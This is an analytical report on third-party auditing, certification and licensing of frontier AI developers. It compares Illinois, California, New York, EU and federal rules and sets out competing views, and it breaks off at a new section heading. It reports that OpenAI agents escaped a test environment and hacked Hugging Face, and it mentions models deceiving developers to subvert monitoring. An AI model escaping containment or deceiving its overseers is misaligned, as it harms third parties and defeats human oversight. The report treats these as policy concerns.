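# Third-party audits and certification of AI developers where enforcement is uneven and inspections are rare

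## What audits, certificates and licences are

An audit of an AI developer is a structured check, by an outside party, of whether the company's claims are true and its practices meet a stated standard. This report covers the frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others), which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anyone can try their public products, but outsiders cannot see most of the information relevant to safety, such as how a company tested a model or what its managers did about a bad result. Some of this information is confidential for good reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that other industries handled the same problem by letting independent auditors read private records and publish a conclusion that outsiders can rely on.

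Governments quickly took up the idea of third-party AI audits in 2026. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law creating a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are outside assessors of AI systems, and another creating a state registry of AI auditors (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Later that month, executives of six technology companies signed a White House accord that promises external auditors. Nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). These plans include audits, certificates, registries and licences, which are easy to confuse.

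### The terms

The definitions below draw mainly on Brundage and colleagues and on ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing, inspection and certification.

| Term | What it is | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A measurement of some property of a model, or of the organization that runs it | Whether the result is acceptable |
| Verification | Confirmation that a specific claim is true | Whether the claim covers what matters |
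| Audit | A systematic check of claims and practices against requirements fixed beforehand | Anything outside the audit's scope, and whether the requirements are any good |
| Certification | A statement by a body other than the company that the company or product met a standard at the time of the check | Whether it still does |
| Accreditation | Approval of an auditor or certifier by a body above it | Whether a given audit reached the right answer |
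| Registration | An entry on an official list | Competence, unless the list has entry conditions |
| Licence | A government permission without which an activity is illegal, and which the government can withdraw | Whether the activity is harmless |

A company can also attest to its own conformity. In ISO/IEC vocabulary, this is called a declaration, and certification refers only to attestation by a third party. A third party must be independent of the company and have no interest as a user of the product. An outside consultant who acts on the company's behalf and under its control still counts as the company checking itself. The vocabulary also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from control by those being checked, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome of the check. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract may be independent without being impartial.

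Verification is also limited to past events and results already obtained. A claim about intended future use calls for what ISO/IEC call validation, which confirms only that the claim is plausible. An auditor can verify that a company ran certain tests in April, but can only validate a claim that the model will behave well among millions of users next winter. Most people who ask whether a developer is "safe" are asking about future behaviour.

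A licence differs from a certificate in having legal force. A statement of conformity gives no legal guarantee by itself, and a company can usually trade without one. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, described licensing as mandatory certification before release and recorded the worry that it would favour companies already in the market. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the experts who advised Newsom in November 2026 proposed that California license the auditors, which would not itself license the developers they audit.

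### One claim through the chain

A developer makes a claim, such as "we test every new model for help with biological weapons before release". An auditor tests the claim, an accreditor or registry vets the auditor, and a regulator acts on the auditor's findings.

A company's promise to test a model before release can itself be a problem, because it doesn't set a pass mark. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology, had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. On its Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, the newer version scored 52.0% and beat every human expert who had taken the test. SecureBio concluded that the models' potential to help expert actors with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". GPT-5.5 later became OpenAI's flagship. This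 is consistent with a promise to test, which leaves the company free to decide what to do about the result. "Before release" is also loose, because a company can use a model internally long before the public sees it.

Readers of the claim often cannot see the results either. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, proposed a tiered scheme under which some findings from biology tests go only to trusted experts and others stay private, arguing that wide circulation could itself create a hazard. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but it means readers need someone else to check the results. To give readers more information, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, under which developers would disclose what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions.

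SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 was an evaluation because it measured one model. To confirm a claim about every model a company had trained, an auditor would need a complete list of those models and some reason to believe the list. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, and testing a single model does not solve it, however thorough the testing.

SecureBio reported gaps in its evaluation. OpenAI's biological content filters were off during the GPT-5.5 tests so that the evaluators could see the model's underlying ability. SecureBio did not systematically assess how well the safeguards would hold up against a determined user, and the model refused so many of one set of protein-design tasks that the remaining data supported few conclusions. For the next flagship, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records that the evaluators kept control of their methods. They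 measured the model's abilities before release, but ran their benchmark of the biological safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of organizations in June. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best performers on that benchmark refuse more than 90%. OpenAI may well have run its own safeguard tests earlier, but outsiders would have to trust the company about the results.

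Evaluators can also run short of time. Before the release of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days and gave it four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. An evaluator in that position can refuse the job, but then may not get the next one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the auditor registry, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

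Auditors therefore need oversight too, and that oversight can fail if its requirements are too weak. The California registry comes with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to the governor's release as printed in Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). An auditor could meet all of these standards while knowing very little about viruses. The licence the November panel recommended would go further, since the state could revoke it from an auditor that lacked technical expertise or independence. At present, much depends on the evaluators' own choices. SecureBio, for example, follows AEF-1 and adds to it voluntarily.

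The field is also small, with a few dozen organizations worldwide by one estimate quoted by NPR, so the same experts are involved at more than one stage of oversight. SecureBio belongs to a consortium that will supply biological evaluations, including its Virology Capabilities Test, to the European Commission. This is a sensible use of scarce expertise, but if the test misses a risk, the developer's outside evaluator and the Commission will both miss it, and two reassuring results will provide about as much assurance as one.

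Governments have certified evaluators that went on to fail on a large scale. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, gives the example of credit rating agencies, which were government-certified but still gave top ratings to bad packages of loans in the years before the 2008 crash.

The regulator is last in the chain, and it may lack the power to act, never see the finding, or see it and do nothing. Under the White House accord, the companies promise an external auditor, but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document names no supervising agency and sets no penalties. California's November recommendations would have verifiers give unredacted findings to state regulators, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, but the legislature has yet to vote on them. Public officials can also act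 without an audit. In the same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The suit seeks to hold the company responsible for cyberattacks that its agents had already carried out, whereas an audit regime is supposed to catch problems before they lead to such attacks.

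### Compliance and adequacy

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, documents on how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, while in an adequacy audit, the auditor checks whether following it is enough. A developer can therefore comply fully with an inadequate framework. For example, if the framework requires four days of biology testing, a developer that tests for four days complies, even if four days is too short to find a dangerous ability. A compliance auditor may have no mandate to raise that problem.

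An audit checks a company against requirements fixed beforehand, so the result depends heavily on who writes them. A company that writes its own can pass more easily by promising less. The Frontier Model Forum's (2025) report on third-party assessments treats them largely as a way to confirm developers' own evaluations and claims "where appropriate". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do that and also measure the company against regulations and the industry's best practice. Under California's November plan, the state would set baseline standards for every developer.

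Compliance audits have the advantage that an auditor can establish whether the company ran the tests. Judging adequacy is harder because it takes a science of measurement that barely exists. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to conclude much from test results beyond the settings of the test. Adequacy findings will therefore rely heavily on expert judgement for some time, and two competent auditors might disagree. That seems a weak reason to stop at compliance, though, since the public will probably read a pass as a verdict on safety whatever the small print. Accountants call this mismatch the expectations gap. People believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, but the auditor's mandate is narrower than that. At the least, a certificate ought to state whether the auditor assessed compliance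 or adequacy.

A description of an audit should also specify what is being audited. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, divide AI audits into those of the model, of security and of governance. An audit of a model examines what the model can and will do. An audit of an organization also covers security and governance: who can access the model, how well the company protects it from theft, and who can stop a release. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole company from a test of one component.

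For example, SecureBio asked the launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol to design genetic sequences that slip past the screening systems of companies that sell synthetic DNA, and it refused outright. A "railfree" variant, which had no filters and had not been trained to refuse, set a new high score on the same task, though by a method that would be inconvenient in practice. OpenAI had both variants. The launch candidate's refusal is reassuring about the product, but the risk from the railfree variant depends on who can access it and how well it is secured, which only an audit of the organization would cover.

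### Uneven and infrequent

Enforcement is uneven when the same conduct by a developer gets different treatment in different places, which can happen in four ways.

- Duties differ. A California law of 2025 requires developers to disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents, while the European Union's AI Act, on NPR's account, recommends outside evaluators for large developers without requiring them.
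- Auditors differ in access and in ties to the company. SecureBio had four business days with Astra. The consulting firm Accenture will have employee-like access at Anthropic, and it also has a separate business arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies.
- Penalties range from nothing, as under the White House accord, to the loss of a licence.
- Regulators' resources differ, and two identical statutes will have different force if one regulator has the staff to read the audit reports and the other does not. Stein and colleagues, who compared nine audit regimes in other high-risk industries, put the need in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU at possibly hundreds of employees. They call the estimate a rough first approximation.

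Inspections can be infrequent because rounds are far apart or because each round reaches only a small share of firms. If a regulator picks a quarter of firms at random every year, a firm waits four years between visits on average. Both factors affect the detection probability, which is the chance that somebody finds a violation in a given period. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator could plausibly visit them all in each round, and the time between rounds is likely to matter more for them.

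A year between audits is long by the standards of the industry. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, and Astra was out by the end of September. An auditor who finished an annual review of OpenAI in March would have seen none of the three in finished form. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose certificates that lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, "surveillance" means the repeated checks that keep a statement of conformity valid; without them, a certificate only describes what the auditor found at the time.

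Suppose a developer presents a certificate from last January stating that it complied with its own safety framework. The developer chose and paid the auditor, who is listed on a state register. The developer has since released two new models, and no regulator has opened a case. What can an outsider infer from the certificate?

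## What the law requires of AI developers in each jurisdiction

An outsider interpreting a developer's audit certificate should ask which law, if any, required the audit. As of December 2026, no US law yet requires frontier developers to be audited. Illinois has enacted an annual audit requirement, but it starts in 2028. California has written rules for AI auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one. New York and the European Union impose safety duties on developers, but neither has a general audit requirement.

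| Law | Outside audit | Who picks and pays the auditor | What the public can read | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Required every year | The developer | A summary and a redacted audit report | Attorney general; $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Not required | No rule | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Attorney general; $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
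| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary | The developer may pay | A register of auditors, but not their reports | Government Operations Agency; an auditor can lose its status | Registry by December 2027; registration compulsory from January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Not required | No rule | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
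| EU AI Act | Not required, though its Code of Practice commits signatories to outside evaluators for some models | The developer | Summaries of safety documents, where needed to manage risk | European Commission; €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

Illinois requires a safety framework and an audit only from large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A start-up that used investors' money to train an equally powerful model would have to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents, but it would not need an audit until its revenue passed that threshold.

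### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 52 votes to 5 and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance. Both duties begin on the same day, so an auditor who started work early in 2028 would have little conduct under the Act to examine. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the public may wait until late 2028 or longer for the first report.

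The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to one section, which covers the safety framework, the reports that developers publish with new models, regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report critical safety incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit does not cover them. An auditor might still come across an unreported incident, because the framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations in general.

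The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased models, and manages the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. The Act sets no minimum standard for any of them, so the audit is a compliance audit. The auditor comes closest to judging quality in the required assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out.

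**Independence.** The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The Act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether selling other services to the developer would count. Accenture's arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools would be a test case if Accenture audited Anthropic under this law. The Act also does not require developers to change auditors periodically or stop an auditor's staff from moving to the developer afterwards. The audit report must list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, so the drafters seem to have expected that some would remain.

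The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Illinois has no licence or registry for auditors, so the developer initially decides who is competent. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which are still at an early stage for frontier AI.

**Access.** The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These restrictions have a good reason, since a stolen audit file could help someone attack the developer. However, they could leave the auditor with few records, and anyone checking the audit a year later might have little evidence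 to work from.

The Act refers only to materials, not to testing the models or interviewing staff, and it provides no way to settle a dispute about what is reasonably necessary. An auditor who wanted to run new tests would probably have to negotiate for them. The report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, which is the reader's main protection.

The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section, a phrase the Illinois General Assembly did not define. For example, a developer might commit in its framework to running biology tests before every release, then run them on time for four models and late for a fifth. One auditor could reasonably find substantial compliance with one deviation. Another could decide that a late test on the most capable model defeats the purpose of the framework. The auditor must also describe and explain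 any "material deviations", which would help readers judge for themselves, but the auditor decides which deviations are material.

The penalty clause has no such qualifier. A developer is liable if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so a company could get a favourable audit report and still owe a penalty for a deviation that the report describes.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, which administers the Act. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other legal requirements. It must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow.

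The officials can request the report, but it is subject to the same redactions. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps through litigation. Ordinarily, though, the regulator may know little more about an audit than an attentive member of the public.

Only the attorney general can sue for the Act's penalties, and private citizens cannot sue under it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document, failing to report a critical incident and not following the company's own framework. A bad audit finding carries no penalty by itself. The Act also sets no penalty for an auditor who writes a false report, although fraud laws might apply. A $1 million penalty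 is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer above the $500 million revenue threshold.

From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This is a registration requirement rather than a licence, because the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the Act states no grounds on which the agency may refuse or withdraw it. A developer that operated for a full year without filing would face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000, plus the unpaid fees.

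A large developer must, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies, send the agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. These confidential summaries may be more useful to regulators than the annual audit, because developers release new models so often. But they are the company's own account, and no one outside the company has to check them before it submits them.

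Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. An incident generally counts only if it involves death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as serious harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring also counts, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A cyberattack by runaway agents that cost the victim $10 million and injured nobody might therefore go unreported. From 2029, the agency will publish an anonymized, aggregated report of incidents each year, so readers may not learn which developer was responsible.

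### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to be audited

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to undergo third-party safety audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a compromise based on transparency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Advocates of stricter rules complain that its threshold for a reportable incident is too high to cover events like this year's hackings by AI agents.

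The two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 regulate auditors. AB 1405 creates a register, and from January 1, 2029, only auditors on it may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier, the independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors that can show the Government Operations Agency that they have expertise in assessing AI risks.

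Registering as an auditor looks easy under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor supplies its contact details, any accreditations it holds, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. Each audit team must have any specialized expertise that the audit needs, but the agency does not have to test this before registering an auditor. The agency may investigate after a complaint, and must let the auditor fix the problem or contest the finding before removing it from the register. An incompetent auditor could therefore keep working until someone complained.

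AB 1405 is more specific than the Illinois law about auditors' independence. Auditors may not check their own work. Former employees of a company may not audit matters for which they had material responsibility there within the past 12 months. Audit staff may not seek a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law lets them take one once their part in the audit ends. That seems a significant concession, because an auditor who hopes to join the company has a reason to please it well before any job negotiations begin.

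The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and reporting if they comply with their profession's standards. The state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

California's AB 1405 requires the audit report to describe what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access, a useful safeguard that Illinois law does not explicitly require. The auditor must also keep the evidence behind its results for at least 10 years, whereas an Illinois developer can forbid the auditor to keep any documents. But the California report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

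The IVO tier has a similar gap. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but it need not report what it found at the companies it assessed. An IVO may charge those companies "reasonable market rates" if the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's status, and these must take account of conflicts of interest, poor records, misrepresentations and cybersecurity lapses.

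SB 813 gives developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor. The wording mentions performing an audit but not passing it. Presumably the plaintiff could then cite the auditor's criticisms, so a company with a known weakness might prefer not to have an audit. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 counts as a state endorsement, and the agency must state on its website that registering an auditor is not a recommendation.

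Newsom then sped up the timetable by signing Executive Order N-9-26 on September 18. It requires the agency to publish the criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, instead of by the start of 2028, and also brings forward the registry. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives the registry deadline as December 1, 2027, while Mondaq gives both that date and May 1. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029, about a year after Illinois starts requiring audits.

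The order also asked for the recommendations that a panel of experts helped to produce in November. These would make verification compulsory throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. CalMatters reported that the panel also suggested the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, instead of having companies hire their own. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident.

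None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and Newsom has suggested a special session. But he leaves office in January, so the decision will probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra.

### New York and the European Union

New York's lawmakers removed an audit clause from the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier developers, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act is now close to California's SB 53. Both require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit requirement as the notable difference between Illinois and the other two states. A developer that operates in all three will probably use one framework for all of them, in which case the Illinois audit could also be informative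 for readers in New York and California.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the US threshold. Developers of such models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act allows developers to do the testing themselves.

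Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories commit to letting independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks. Exceptions apply if a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if a company looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Because there are so few evaluators worldwide, companies might often be able to claim the second exception. The commitment covers tests of models, so a signatory could meet it without any outside audit of its governance.

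The European Commission has much stronger powers than the authorities in Illinois. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models with fines. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers have no say in which experts the Commission appoints, so these evaluations avoid the main conflict of interest in the Illinois scheme.

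EU fines can also be much larger. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the EU maximum of 3% is $300 million, a hundred times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation. However, the Commission has to decide to open a case, while the Illinois audit will happen every year whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

### Federal plans

At the federal level, the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. A signatory that never hired an external auditor would break its promise, but the accord provides no way to enforce that promise.

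The accord would probably not satisfy Illinois either. The state can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own Act only if the federal rules require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the Act's or stricter. Morrison Foerster points out that California and New York have similar clauses without that condition.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill pending in Congress, would displace state law on frontier developers. A proposal in November would turn that override into a federal floor, a national minimum that lets stricter state laws stand. An override could cancel the Illinois audit requirement before anyone has carried out the first audit. Under a floor, Illinois could keep the requirement, and California could still adopt the November recommendations.

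### Enforcement so far

Illinois and New York have nothing to enforce until 2027. In California, SB 53 has been in force for nearly a year, but the state's best-known case against a frontier developer relies on more general law. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over an attack in July, in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

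California's attorney general sued OpenAI for public nuisance and under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which applies to businesses of every kind, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. These grounds allow remedies well beyond the fines in SB 53. Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). At least eight states were already suing the company, but over harm to ChatGPT users. Developers in the United States therefore face legal exposure from much more than the frontier laws, and a state with a weak audit statute can still take them to court.

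The state can struggle to find out what happened. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reported that Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. His office claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. According to the complaint, the company responded to subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted documents.

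OpenAI disputes this account. It told CBS News that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. No court has tested the allegations. If they are true, an auditor with regular access might have learned about the earlier incidents before the attack. But under the Illinois rules, the attorney general might still have received the report with the important parts redacted.

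Regulators will also need money. AB 1405 funds California's registry through annual fees on auditors. These fees cannot exceed the reasonable cost of administering that law, so they will not fund oversight of developers. A California Legislature analysis of the bill quoted a warning that overlapping oversight of auditors could raise costs, and the enacted law divides that oversight between the agency and the Board of Accountancy.

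Illinois will charge each large frontier developer an equal or proportionate share of what the agency expects to spend on administering the Act, plus any deficit from earlier years. The Act sets no cap on the total. In principle, the agency could hire enough experts to read every audit report closely and charge the cost to the developers, which are few and very rich.

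## Four views on what audits can achieve

Illinois lawmakers voted to require an annual audit of frontier developers, New York lawmakers removed such a requirement from their bill, and six companies promised the White House that they would hire an auditor, though nobody can force them to. These choices reflect a disagreement about what an audit can do. One camp trusts private auditors as long as the state supervises them, and a second wants public inspectors. A third thinks that weakly enforced audits do harm, and a fourth thinks that mandatory audits have come too early. Few people fit neatly into one camp. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued at various times for parts of three.

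### Private auditors under public supervision

The case for private auditors starts from the shortage of expertise in government. Brundage and colleagues want a market of for-profit and nonprofit auditors so that the public need not depend on companies assessing themselves, or on governments having enough technical staff to keep up with the industry. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more radical version called regulatory markets. The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and each AI company must buy oversight from one of them. The private regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways of reaching those outcomes, and any that fail to achieve them lose their licence.

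The next premise is that someone will reward an honest audit. Insurers are the most promising candidates because they have a reason to distrust a flattering report if they would have to pay for a disaster. Brundage and colleagues want governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require developers that sell to the state to have insurance that explicitly covers those risks. They also want public purchasing rules to require audits, with the strictest requirements in fields like health and defence.

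Courts could reward audits too. California's SB 813 makes an audit relevant evidence when someone sues over harm from an AI system. Fathom, the nonprofit that promoted SB 813, had a co-author on the Brundage paper. Dean Ball, another co-author, has separately proposed a bigger reward. Under his proposal, private bodies authorized by the government would certify developers that opt in, and those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

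Ball's bargain would give companies a strong reason to volunteer. But a developer that nobody can sue over misuse has little need to insure against it, so no insurer would check that part of the auditor's work. Amodei opposes any such trade. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that liability alone would not ensure safety either.

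The remaining premise is that public supervision can keep private auditors honest. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The new body would be a nonprofit whose standards need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers and work on standard terms, so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between developers and audit firms would have to wait before starting the new job. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

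No jurisdiction has adopted this whole package. Illinois will require audits in 2028 but has no body to license the auditors, so someone could accept the argument for supervised private auditors and still expect little from the Illinois audits.

Some recent evidence suggests that outside experts can find things a company's own reports leave out. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, to review internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and interview employees. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration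 that was occurring".

That is an impressive result for a private body, but METR is an unusual one. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models. It was also there by invitation, and Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely it could report the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The episode is much better evidence for the claim about expertise than for the claim that auditors will be frank about paying clients.

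### Public inspectors and licences

Supporters of public inspection worry most about people who never chose to deal with the developer. Customers who dislike a company's safety record can go elsewhere, but people harmed by an engineered virus or a runaway cyberattack have no such choice. The evidence an inspector would need is also dangerous if it leaks. For both reasons, supporters think the inspector should answer to the public and have legal powers.

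The main comparative evidence comes from Stein and colleagues, who studied nine audit regimes in other industries. They looked for critical sectors that innovate quickly, as measured by patents. The regimes covered the approval of civil aircraft, radio devices and medical software; cybersecurity at nuclear plants, government contractors and power grids; company accounts; the monitoring of financial securities; and large online platforms. All were American except the one for online platforms.

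They divided an audit into three steps: designing it, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence. They asked who carried out each step in each industry. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only judge the auditors.

Four conditions went with a larger public role:

- The information is sensitive.
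- It is expensive to verify that a company follows the rules.
- The risks are poorly understood.
- Outsiders could suffer serious harm.

Public bodies were also more involved in industries with few firms. To rank the cases, Stein and colleagues estimated how well people understand each field's risks from rough proxies, such as the length of its technical standards and the share still being drafted.

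Frontier AI meets all of these conditions, at least for the most dangerous capabilities. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. They think private firms under public oversight may be more efficient at auditing governance and security, and at running tests that only feed a model inputs and read its outputs. Officials might also appoint private auditors from a pool based on expertise, so that developers don't choose their own. Public money and industry fees would pay for the system.

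The study records who audits but does not measure whether the audits work, an important gap that its authors acknowledge. Instead, it assumes that a regime is effective when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. Its nine cases can show that governments tend to step in when the stakes are high, but governments might do that because voters demand it. The study therefore offers little evidence that public inspectors prevent accidents.

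Other proponents go further and want the state to be able to stop a release. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested licensing to the US Senate in 2023. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must approve. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. Either an agency or private organizations authorized and inspected by the government could do the testing, so the proposal allows for Hadfield's private regulators.

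A power to block a release is slightly weaker than a licence, because the developer may go ahead unless the government acts. It also applies only at public release, so it would not have prevented OpenAI's models from attacking Hugging Face from a test environment in July. The security standards and incident reports in Amodei's plan might have helped, but an inspector would have to watch the company's internal work to catch such a problem in time.

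### Embedded evaluators

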